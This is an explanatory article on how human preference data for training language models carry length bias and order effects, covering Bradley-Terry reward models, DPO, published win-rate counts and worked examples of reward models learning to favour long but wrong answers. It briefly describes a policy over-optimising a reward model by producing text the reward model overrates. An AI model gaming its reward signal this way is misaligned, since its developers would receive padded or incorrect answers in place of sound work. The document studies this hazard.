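# Length Bias and Annotator Order Effects in Human Preference Data for Language Models

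## How human preferences are collected and turned into a training signal

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but is not yet a good assistant. Further training makes it more useful, and an important part of that training uses human preference data, which are records of which of two answers a person thought better. The best-known method for training on these data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gained wide attention with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

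Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a helpful explanation or a good poem, whereas most people can read two and pick one. These choices are easy to collect and store, but they leave out the reasons behind them, which may have little to do with quality. An annotator (the person who judges the answers) may favour an answer because it is long, or choose differently depending on which answer appears first on the screen or what came up earlier in the session. Training can then carry these biases into the finished model.

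### From the screen to a preference pair

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. Two models received a prompt asking who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. This produced a preference pair, which is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected.

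The chosen answer in this pair is correct, but it is also 33 words long, while the rejected answer is only two. The pair doesn't show whether correctness or length determined the annotator's choice.

Annotation screens vary a good deal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces the one Anthropic used in its early work on Claude. The annotator holds a conversation with the model, sees two possible answers and marks a preference on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Other designs use five points with a tie in the middle. Before training, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer was preferred. Companies also show ordinary users of chat products two answers and ask which is better. Lambert notes that researchers have not studied well how small changes to the interface affect people's behaviour.

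*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, is the most influential early account of the whole process. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who mainly wrote example answers and compared outputs. To save time, it had them rank four to nine answers to each prompt instead of judging two. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranked prompt produced between 6 and 36 preference pairs. The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second labeller would have reversed roughly one choice in four. With that many close calls, even a slight preference for the longer or the first answer can decide a fair number of them.

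### The reward model

Developers next train a reward model, which scores answers to predict which one people would choose. It is usually a language model with a small final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. Its score for answer y to prompt x is written r(x, y).

To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has served for ranking everything from chess players to soft drinks. It assumes that the probability of choosing one answer over another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

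P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

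Training starts from the labels and works back to the scores. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points lower. Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong affect its parameters most. Liu and colleagues point out that when the score is a weighted sum of features, this procedure is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Any feature that tends to separate chosen answers from rejected ones, including word count, can therefore receive a weight.

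### From scores to a tuned model

The language model that developers want to improve is the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is only an approximation, however, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint may end up producing text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy maximises the average of

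r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. A large β keeps the policy close to home.

In best-of-N, the policy writes N answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This does not change the policy's parameters. Rejection sampling is similar, but it also trains the policy on the highest-scoring answers. Lambert reports that rejection sampling usually uses 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

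Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes the policy on preference pairs without training a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The penalised objective above has an exact solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. Turning that around expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

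The two answers in a pair share a prompt, so the last term cancels when their rewards are subtracted. The remaining difference goes into the Bradley-Terry loss, which developers can minimise directly by adjusting the policy. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer, relative to its starting value, by more than that of the rejected one. It is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but it still assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

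### What the method assumes about a label

One assumption in that account is that a label depends only on the prompt and the two answers, apart from chance. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) write this as the condition that the probabilities of a beating b and of b beating a sum to one, whichever answer the annotator sees first. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the label but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which instructions applied that week.

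When hidden context exists, training still produces plausible scores, and the developer gets no warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on randomly drawn pairs, the learned scores rank answers by their average chance of being preferred to the others across the contexts in the data.

The other assumption is that the labels are independent. The loss adds up over pairs as though each label were a separate toss of a weighted coin, which is how the classical model treats comparisons, as in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020). According to Cattelan's *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), the outcomes are independent if a different person makes each comparison, but it is more realistic to expect them to depend on one another when one person makes many comparisons.

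Preference datasets usually contain many judgments from each annotator. About 40 contractors labeled OpenAI's reward-model dataset of 33,000 prompts, or roughly 800 each if they had shared it evenly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the pairs from a single ranking were so strongly correlated that shuffling them into the data as separate items made the reward model overfit after a single pass. OpenAI therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt together. This accounts for answers that recur in several pairs, but not for an annotator whose standards change between the first prompt of the day and the last. Lambert lists this shift in preference over many consecutive labels among the things that the usual problem statement ignores.

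A more basic worry is that annotators may have no settled preferences to report. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) supports this worry with experiments in which annotators failed to notice that someone had swapped their choices. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard model is a fair approximation when one answer is clearly better, but a poor one when people have to form a judgement on the spot.

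### Length bias and the wish for a fuller answer

Length bias is a preference, in people or in a model, for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. Longer answers often contain more, and Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) accept in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length in RLHF, that optimising for length may be legitimate when it brings more information. For example, a person who asks how to treat a burn is not showing a bias by preferring the answer that also covers when to see a doctor.

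A counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer that differ in one feature with the rest as constant as possible, can help separate a preference for length from a preference for useful content. In the South African example, suppose annotators compare GPT-4's full answer with one that says only "Cyril Ramaphosa". Both are correct, but some annotators may reasonably prefer the longer one for its warning about dates, because a language model's knowledge stops at some date and the user may not know which. If they still choose the longer version when the warning is replaced with a sentence that merely restates the question, they are favoring length itself. In practice, it is hard to add words without changing anything else, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a caveat is content or padding. Length bias is more damaging when it leads annotators to prefer a long wrong answer to a short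 correct one.

Length bias is compatible with the Bradley-Terry model. An answer's length is a property of the answer, so r(x, y) can depend on it, and if annotators reliably favour long answers, the reward model can fit their choices very well and predict new ones. The problem is treating the score as a measure of quality. Asking the same annotators again will not reveal this problem either, because a steady preference for length would look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues give the similar example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so may answer very consistently while measuring something other than what the researchers intended.

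### Three things that "order" can mean

The order in which things appear is not part of the prompt or the answers, so order effects violate the first assumption, and some also violate independence. "Order" can mean three different things, which need different remedies. For example, an annotator might have sixty pairs to judge in a session.

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of where it stands on the screen, for example first or second. Statisticians know the same problem from sport, where the home team has an edge, and Cattelan describes the usual treatment, an extra term for the advantage:

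P(A chosen when A is first) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) + b)

Ordinary reward models leave out b, the effect of presentation order. If b is 0.4, the first of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time instead of 50%. The chance that A wins when shown first and the chance that B wins when shown first then sum to 1.2, but the standard model requires them to sum to 1.

An order effect occurs when an item's place in the annotator's sequence changes how the annotator judges it. Annotators may read the fifty-eighth pair more hastily than the third, or a mediocre answer may look good after a run of bad ones. Randomly swapping left and right is a sensible precaution against position bias, but it does not reduce order effects.

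Grouping means showing related answers or questions together or one after another. For example, ten medical questions in a row form a group, as do the four to nine answers that OpenAI's labellers ranked for each prompt. The other items in a group can change how labellers judge an answer, even if the order within the group is random.

Some inconsistency in annotators' choices is harmless. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They distinguish this from variation that depends on surface wording or presentation order, which a model should not learn. The harm from such variation depends largely on the study's design. If answer order is randomized, position bias mostly adds noise. If one model's answers always come first, the reward model may learn to favor that model's style because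 of wins that were due to position.

### Where human preferences still matter in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. For mathematics and code, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance against a known solution. They must still decide what else to reward, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists answer length as one option. Where a program can't check the answer, the two dominant signals are preferences and rubrics, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, which a language model typically applies to each answer.

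Language models can also make the comparisons, at far lower cost than people. Lambert advises newcomers to start with this AI feedback, but reports that leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. How they mix the two is not public. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French state website that collects prompts and votes from the public in French. Its developers warn of another form of hidden context, response speed, because a faster response may seem more reliable to voters regardless of its content.

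Length bias is easier to study in published datasets than order effects, because anyone can count the words in a response, but position and session order are available only if they were recorded. Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it.

AI feedback does not avoid the problem either. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Human labels would be an exception to this rule if annotators shared a preference for longer responses. The widely copied instructions for MT-Bench, a test of chat models, tell the judging model to avoid position bias and disregard the length of the responses.

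## Do people prefer longer answers, and when are they right to?

The simplest way to check whether people prefer longer answers is to count how often they choose the longer answer in a preference pair. Researchers call this share "length heuristic accuracy" because it is how often always picking the longer answer would match the label. A figure near 50% would mean that length doesn't help predict the label.

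Singhal and colleagues calculated how often the longer answer was preferred in three datasets. In WebGPT, which has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions, annotators chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. In 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical site Stack Exchange, the longer answer had more upvotes 59.6% of the time. The figure was 63.1% for RLCD, a set of 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies, but no person chose between those replies. A language model wrote the rejected ones under prompts that asked for bad answers, for example by adding "generate unhelpful outputs", and the prompts determined the labels. The 63.1% therefore measures how often the model wrote less when asked for a bad answer, and is not evidence about readers.

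Newer counts vary even more. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had people and twelve AI judges compare the same 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. People favoured the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and the AI judges in 64.9%. In *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared replies from models playing characters in social situations, and the longer reply won only 51.05% of the time. At the other extreme, four AI judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) picked the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided, although the winning summaries were only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

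| Answers compared | Who made the choice | Longer answer chosen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | Singhal and colleagues |
| Stack Exchange | Site users, through upvotes | 59.6% | Singhal and colleagues |
| RLCD | Nobody (labels follow from the prompts) | 63.1% | Singhal and colleagues |
| General requests, seven languages | Human annotators | 60.2% | Mikhailov and colleagues |
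| The same requests | Twelve AI judges | 64.9% | Mikhailov and colleagues |
| Role-play replies | Majority of three or more annotators | 51.05% | Wang and colleagues |
| Summaries of articles | Four AI judges | about 74% | *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* |

These percentages don't measure how much longer the chosen answers are, and the difference can be tiny. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of about three words.

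AI judges seem to lean towards longer answers more than people do. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long-form answers to questions, includes a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge. In 248 of the 419 cases where GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice, it picked a long answer over a concise one.

### Why the figures differ

How much length matters probably depends a good deal on the task. Wang and colleagues told the models to reply in one to three sentences, which leaves little room for one reply to look much more thorough than another. In PRIMEAPE, the paired answers differed by about 91 words on average. On overall quality, AI judges chose the longer answer about as often as people did when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 percentage points more often than people did when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

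The instructions differed as well. Wang and colleagues told annotators to give no credit for correct but redundant analysis. Annotators also had to justify every preference with specific content from the replies, and could not simply write that one was "more thorough". The researchers think these rules and the short replies kept length bias negligible.

However, written justifications are unlikely to be enough on their own. The annotators in *PRIMEAPE* also wrote a reason for every judgement and still favoured the longer answer six times in ten. Nobody has run the same comparisons with and without the *Social Arena* rules, so it is unclear whether the rules or the short replies had the larger effect.

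### Why a count cannot prove bias

The longer answer would win about 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs if annotators decided 11% of them purely by length and length played no part in the rest. It would win just as often if annotators ignored length and the longer answer was better in 55.7% of the pairs.

*JudgmentBench*, an extreme example, generated outputs at several intended levels of quality, and the better output in a pair was the longer one 99.3% of the time. Annotators picked the better output in only 66.9% of comparisons, which means they also chose the longer one about 67% of the time. That rate would look like a strong length bias in most datasets, but these annotators would have matched the intended ranking far more often if they had favored longer outputs more consistently.

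The researchers then tried to reverse the relationship by having twelve of the original annotators return to make 300 judgements comparing the excellent output with a new, longer one. They warn that even this design does not separate length bias from quality, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis and regenerating an output may change more than its length.

The same problem applies to low figures. If a model pads its answers so that the longer one is better only 40% of the time, annotators who choose it 50% of the time are biased towards length, even though an even split looks neutral. The rate at which annotators choose the longer answer is informative only alongside an independent measure of which answer was better.

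### Splitting length into information and desirability

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, tried to work out what people value in a longer answer. They looked at 14 widely used preference datasets and found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones. They argue that length is only a surface feature, and that the quality a judge sees in an answer z to a prompt x has two parts:

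quality(z | x) ∝ desirability(z | x) + information mass(z | x)

Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and the researchers define it as independent of length. Information mass is how much information the answer contains, and it usually grows with length. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is to someone who has seen the prompt.

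They tested desirability and information mass separately. To vary desirability, they prompted GPT-4 for answers that were illogical, biased, toxic, self-contradictory or full of loosely related detail, and kept these about as long as its normal answers. Each type won well under half of its comparisons with the normal answers. They also repeated the normal answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate again fell below 50%. To vary information mass, they asked for concise or detailed answers without mentioning any other quality. Detailed answers beat normal ones, and normal ones beat concise ones.

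The result from the pasted answers is the most useful here because it suggests that a judge who favours longer answers doesn't necessarily favour extra words of any kind. But the judge in these experiments was GPT-4, and AI judges may treat length differently from people. The results also show only that both parts of the formula can affect the win rate, not that the two add up as the formula says.

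Conditional entropy is also an imperfect measure of information, since a paragraph of irrelevant facts is hard to predict and so scores highly. Hu and colleagues handle this by counting irrelevant detail as low desirability. That is reasonable, but it leaves the difficult question of whether the extra material is useful to the reader to desirability, the part of the formula that is supposed to be independent of length.

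### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

A more direct approach keeps the answer fixed and varies the amount of text around it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with 179 participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each participant saw a language model's answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and others with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Different participants saw different versions of the same answer, so its correctness didn't change with the length of the explanation.

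Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements, and most confident in answers with long explanations. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a participant gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

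The long explanations gave reasons rather than empty padding. A reader who knew the subject might have spotted the bad reasons, but most participants did not know it. When they overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

The study measured confidence in single answers, not choices between two. But a longer explanation makes an answer seem more likely to be true whether or not it is, so an annotator who has to pick the more accurate of two answers will presumably favor the one with the longer explanation.

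### When the longer answer is wrong

Wu and Aji (2023) tested actual choices in *Style Over Substance*. They took 40 questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 write answers of about 100 and about 50 words, some correct and some with deliberate errors. They then checked and edited the answers by hand. The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

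They recruited 377 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 20 annotators they call experts, who all held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They used the annotators' choices to calculate an Elo rating for each type of answer. Elo, the rating system used in chess, has the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry model but a different scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

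| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The crowd workers rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones. Their Elo ratings imply that the long wrong answer would beat the short correct one about 58% of the time, while the experts' ratings imply only about 31%, counting a tie as half a win.

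Crowd workers and experts treated length similarly but errors very differently. Halving a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points with crowd workers and 133 with experts. Adding several major errors to a 100-word answer lowered its rating by only 66 points with crowd workers but 270 with experts, who were much more likely to notice when an answer was wrong. The experts' ratings come from only 200 comparisons, so the exact figures are rough.

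Part of the preference for length was probably legitimate, because the judging criteria included the level of detail. Wu and Aji therefore also asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This helped GPT-4 more than it helped the crowd workers, who rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones. Both human groups also rated the long correct answers as more accurate than the short correct ones, by 93 points for crowd workers and 140 for experts, although neither version contained deliberate errors. Some annotators may have taken "accurate" to include "complete". If not, length affected their accuracy ratings when it should not have.

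### Why length is a tempting shortcut

An annotator can see which answer is longer without reading either. Checking which is correct may mean looking up several claims, and a longer answer usually contains more of them. The annotators for *PRIMEAPE*, who were told to read carefully and check facts when needed, spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, at about $25 an hour, or $5 a pair. That time included writing reasons for five separate judgements, so a single choice would be quicker. At the same pace, the WebGPT comparisons would take almost 4,000 hours. Wu and Aji's experts took about two minutes per pair, and the crowd workers could submit after 20 seconds.

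Volunteers have even less reason to check. *compar:IA* notes that some users of its site may vote based on length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers carefully.

More time would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with the help of AI explanations or retrieved passages. The time they spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy (r = 0.099). People with this help were also overconfident when they were wrong, with an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. An annotator who already feels fairly sure is unlikely to look something up.

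Relying on length can be reasonable for someone who can't judge an answer's content. When people wrote all the answers, a long one suggested that the writer had put in some effort. Length is a weaker sign of care in a language model's answers, because a model can easily generate extra paragraphs whether or not they add anything. Annotators may well be applying a habit that worked better with human writers.

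### Questions that deserve long answers

Some questions need only a short answer. A person who asks what year the Hubble telescope was launched wants the year, and a history of astronomy gets in the way. But a person who asks how to contest a parking fine needs to know the deadline, what evidence to send and what happens if the appeal fails. An answer that leaves out the deadline could cost them money even if every sentence in it is correct. The longer answer is better here, provided the extra material is true.

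Evidence from real users is consistent with this. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 128,000 English-language votes from Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous answers to their own prompts. Their statistical model estimates the effect of length while holding fixed the answer's accuracy, formatting and tone, and the language model that wrote it. For an average user and prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. They measure length on a logarithmic scale, and their reported figures suggest that one standard deviation longer means very roughly three times as many words.

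Accuracy mattered more than length overall, but mainly when one of the answers was bad. On a ten-point accuracy scale, an answer scoring 7 beat one scoring 3 in 73% of comparisons, while a perfect answer beat one scoring 7 in only 57%. So the extra length mattered slightly more to the average user than the difference between a fairly accurate answer and a perfect one.

The preference for longer answers also depended on the question and the user. A one-standard-deviation shift in one of the researchers' prompt measures raised the longer answer's win rate from 60% to 66%. About 9% of users preferred shorter answers. The researchers point out that someone who usually likes detail may still want a brief explanation on a given day.

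These estimates do not prove that users were right to prefer more text. A language model scored the answers for accuracy, not for whether they covered everything the user needed, so the 60% mixes a reasonable wish for a complete answer with any preference for length alone. It is also a little worrying that users penalised inaccuracy less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tended to win. This may be harmless if many of those prompts asked for things like plans or stories, where accuracy matters less, but we would also expect it if long, tidy answers discouraged people from checking them.

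*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers in its clinical comparisons were systematically longer, which seems easy to defend in medicine because a missing warning can hurt someone. But those answers were not better on the criteria that matter most for safety, and preference scores were negatively associated with those criteria.

Removing the influence of length altogether would discard some of what people reasonably want, and a fixed penalty for each extra word would ignore that some questions need longer answers than others. Some corrections therefore adapt to the question. Counterfactual tests can help show whether a reward model values length more than people do.

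## How a reward model learns to prefer length when longer answers are less correct

When annotators choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one, the reward model has to predict that choice from some feature of the answers, and length is one of the easiest features to learn. What the model learns depends a good deal on the kinds of pairs in the dataset.

### Why ordinary data hide the bias

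In most preference data, length and correctness rise together, because a thorough answer is usually longer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that users sometimes ask for long answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that chosen answers were longer on average in all four large preference datasets they examined. In nearly 50,000 votes by Arena users, chosen answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160.

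Suppose the longer answer in every pair is the more correct one. An annotator who judges only correctness and one who always picks the longer answer will produce the same labels. Reward models trained on either set of labels will be the same and will do well on new pairs from the same source.

A correlation between reward and length is hard to interpret. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 outputs with a reward model trained on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, and longer outputs tended to score higher. The model may reward length itself or content that longer outputs contain more of.

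An annotator who judges correctness and one who counts words disagree only when the longer answer is less correct. The first then picks the shorter answer, and the second picks the longer one. These pairs reveal the bias, but ordinary data may contain few of them.

### A worked example with two kinds of pair

The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and positive above it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference in their scores. Take each pair as longer minus shorter, and suppose that length and correctness make separate contributions:

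log-odds of choosing the longer answer = b + a, if it is more correct

log-odds of choosing the longer answer = b − a, if it is less correct

Here b is the effect of length and a is the effect of correctness. Annotators with no length bias have b = 0. With enough data of both kinds, a reward model that had only these two features would learn b and a as its weights.

Suppose annotators choose the longer answer in 80% of the pairs where it is more correct and in 40% of the pairs where it is less correct. The log-odds of choosing the longer answer are 1.39 and −0.41. Half their sum gives the weight on length, b ≈ 0.49, and half their difference gives the weight on correctness, a ≈ 0.90. These annotators care about correctness nearly twice as much as length, but they would still choose the longer of two equally correct answers about 62% of the time.

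Now suppose that the longer answer is less correct in three quarters of the pairs. It wins 40% of those pairs and 80% of the others, which is 50% overall, so the even split hides the bias. For the same reason, balancing a dataset until longer and shorter answers win equally often may not remove the bias.

A reward model trained on these data would still learn the annotators' length bias if it could identify the more correct answer, because within each kind of pair, the longer answer wins more often than correctness alone would explain. A weaker model that couldn't identify the more correct answer would give length no weight, because in these data length by itself doesn't predict which answer annotators prefer.

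In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) give a more general theory of how models come to rely on features like length. They analyse policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, and identify two ways this reliance can arise. The first is a difference in a feature's average between chosen and rejected answers, for example when chosen answers are longer. The second is leakage, in which length correlates with a feature that people care about and so gains some of that feature's predictive power. In the balanced example, chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, but length and correctness have a correlation of −0.5, so comparing averages would not reveal the problem.

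Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that both routes to reliance on length are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so adding more pairs from the same distribution will not remove it. Their theory assumes that people's preferences depend only on features that matter, such as correctness. A model can therefore come to rely on length even if its annotators are unbiased, and biased annotators increase that reliance.

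The precision of the estimate of b depends mostly on the number of pairs of the rarer kind. With 1,000 pairs split evenly between the two kinds, the standard error of b in the example is about 0.07. If the longer answer is less correct in only 50 of the 1,000, the standard error is about 0.15, and an estimate of 0.49 is compatible with values from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Adding another thousand pairs of the more common kind would hardly reduce the standard error.

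### When every longer answer is less correct

Training a reward model only on pairs whose longer answer is less correct would be a poor way to teach it about length, because such a dataset is as ambiguous as one where the longer answer is always better.

Suppose all the pairs are of this kind and annotators fall for the longer answer in 60% of them. The log-odds are 0.41, so the data fix b − a = 0.41 and nothing else. Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation:

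- b = 0.41 and a = 0, for a model that rewards only length
- b = 1.30 and a = 0.90, for one that values correctness but values length more
- b = 0 and a = −0.41, for one that ignores length and prefers errors
- b = 0.20 and a = −0.20, for one that rewards length and penalises correctness

All four make the same predictions for every pair in the dataset, so their training losses are identical. Which one training reaches depends on the starting weights and the update rule. The longer answer in every pair is less correct, so each training step that raises b lowers a by the same amount. If both weights start at zero, they end at b = 0.20 and a = −0.20. This solution also has the smallest sum of squared weights, so the usual penalties on large weights favour it.

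The resulting reward model gives higher scores to long answers and, other things being equal, to wrong ones. This can happen even if the annotators were the people in the second line of the list, who cared a good deal about correctness but were swayed even more by length.

If annotators are better at spotting errors, the model can learn to penalize length instead. Suppose they choose the longer answer in only 25% of the pairs. The log-odds are −1.10, and the smallest-weight solution is b = −0.55 and a = 0.55. This model rewards correctness, but it would also mark down a full, accurate answer for being long. The annotators might still have been biased towards length, because with the same b of 0.49 as before and an a of 1.59, they would also have chosen the longer answer in 25% of these pairs.

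The two weights are equal in size because the features have equal strength. If length were three times as strong a signal in the model's inputs as correctness, the same argument would put nine tenths of the 0.41 on length, giving b = 0.36 and a = −0.04. That seems closer to reality, since length is much easier to detect than a factual error. Real reward models also have billions of parameters and start from a language model that already encodes some information about which statements are true. The data alone don't determine the split between length and correctness, which also depends on the model's starting point and training method.

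Separating the effects of length and correctness requires some pairs in which the longer answer is more correct and some in which it is less correct. If either kind is missing, pairs of equally correct answers can replace it, because the log-odds of choosing the longer answer in such a pair equal the length effect, b.

### A two-by-two test set

A researcher can find out which rule a reward model has learned by building a small test set with four answers to each prompt: long and correct, short and correct, long and incorrect, and short and incorrect. The researcher then scores all four answers with the model and compares the scores. Held-out pairs from the training distribution won't show which rule the model has learned if all the candidate rules fit that distribution equally well.

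The scores below come from the worked example. A long answer gets b/2 and a short one gets −b/2. A correct answer gets a/2 and an incorrect one gets −a/2. Only the differences within a row matter.

| Training pairs | Long, correct | Short, correct | Long, incorrect | Short, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds; longer answer chosen in 80% and 40% | 0.69 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.69 |
| Longer answer always more correct; chosen in 80% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
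| Longer answer always less correct; chosen in 60% | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Longer answer always less correct; chosen in 25% | 0 | 0.55 | −0.55 | 0 |

The model in the second row appears sound on its training distribution, where every pair contains a long correct answer and a short incorrect one. On the test set, it can't rank a short correct answer against a long incorrect one. In the third row, the highest-scoring answer is long and incorrect, and the lowest-scoring answer is short and correct.

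We can estimate the weight on length by subtracting the short answer's score from the long answer's, once for correct answers and once for incorrect ones, and averaging the two differences. For the weight on correctness, we subtract the incorrect answer's score from the correct answer's at each length and average again. For Wu and Aji's crowd workers, the same calculation on Elo ratings gives about 105 points for length and 50 for the absence of major errors, so a reward model trained on their choices would probably put more weight on length than on correctness.

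The four scores can also show whether length matters more for correct answers or for incorrect ones. The worked example assumes that the effects of length and correctness add up, and the two kinds of pair cannot test this assumption. One kind compares long correct answers with short incorrect ones, the other compares long incorrect answers with short correct ones, and a bonus for answers that are both long and correct can cancel out in the estimates. The effects did not add up for Wu and Aji's experts, who gave less than half as much extra credit for length when an answer contained major errors. This suggests that detail counted for less once they had noticed the mistakes.

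An easier test is to reverse the training correlation in the test data. Moya and colleagues did this with emojis in *Selective Tie Learning*. They took pairs in which the safe reply was always preferred, and inserted emojis so that the safe reply usually had more of them in the training data and fewer in the test data. A model that relies on emojis then loses accuracy. But a reversed test contains mostly one kind of pair, so its single accuracy score reflects only the balance between emojis and safety. A reward model may fail because it rewards emojis heavily or because it can barely recognise a safe reply.

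The same ambiguity can affect a two-by-two set if the errors are too subtle. A reward model that scores correct and incorrect answers alike may give correctness no weight, or may be unable to recognize the errors. Including some blatant errors helps distinguish these cases. The short correct answers also have to be complete enough to satisfy the prompt, or the test will count a reasonable preference for a fuller answer as length bias.

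### Confident mistakes in real reward models

Real preference datasets rarely record which answer was more correct, so researchers must look for the length rule indirectly. Singhal and colleagues followed individual training pairs as they trained reward models for five passes over the data. After each pass except the first, they calculated the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, which they call the model's confidence. A large positive value means the model strongly prefers the chosen answer, and a large negative value means it strongly prefers the rejected one.

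The models' confidence on most pairs stayed near zero throughout, so they learned little from them. The researchers then grouped the pairs by average confidence and calculated how often the longer answer was chosen in each group. That share rose steadily with confidence on WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD. When the model scored the chosen answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one. When it scored the rejected answer much higher, the annotator had usually chosen the shorter one.

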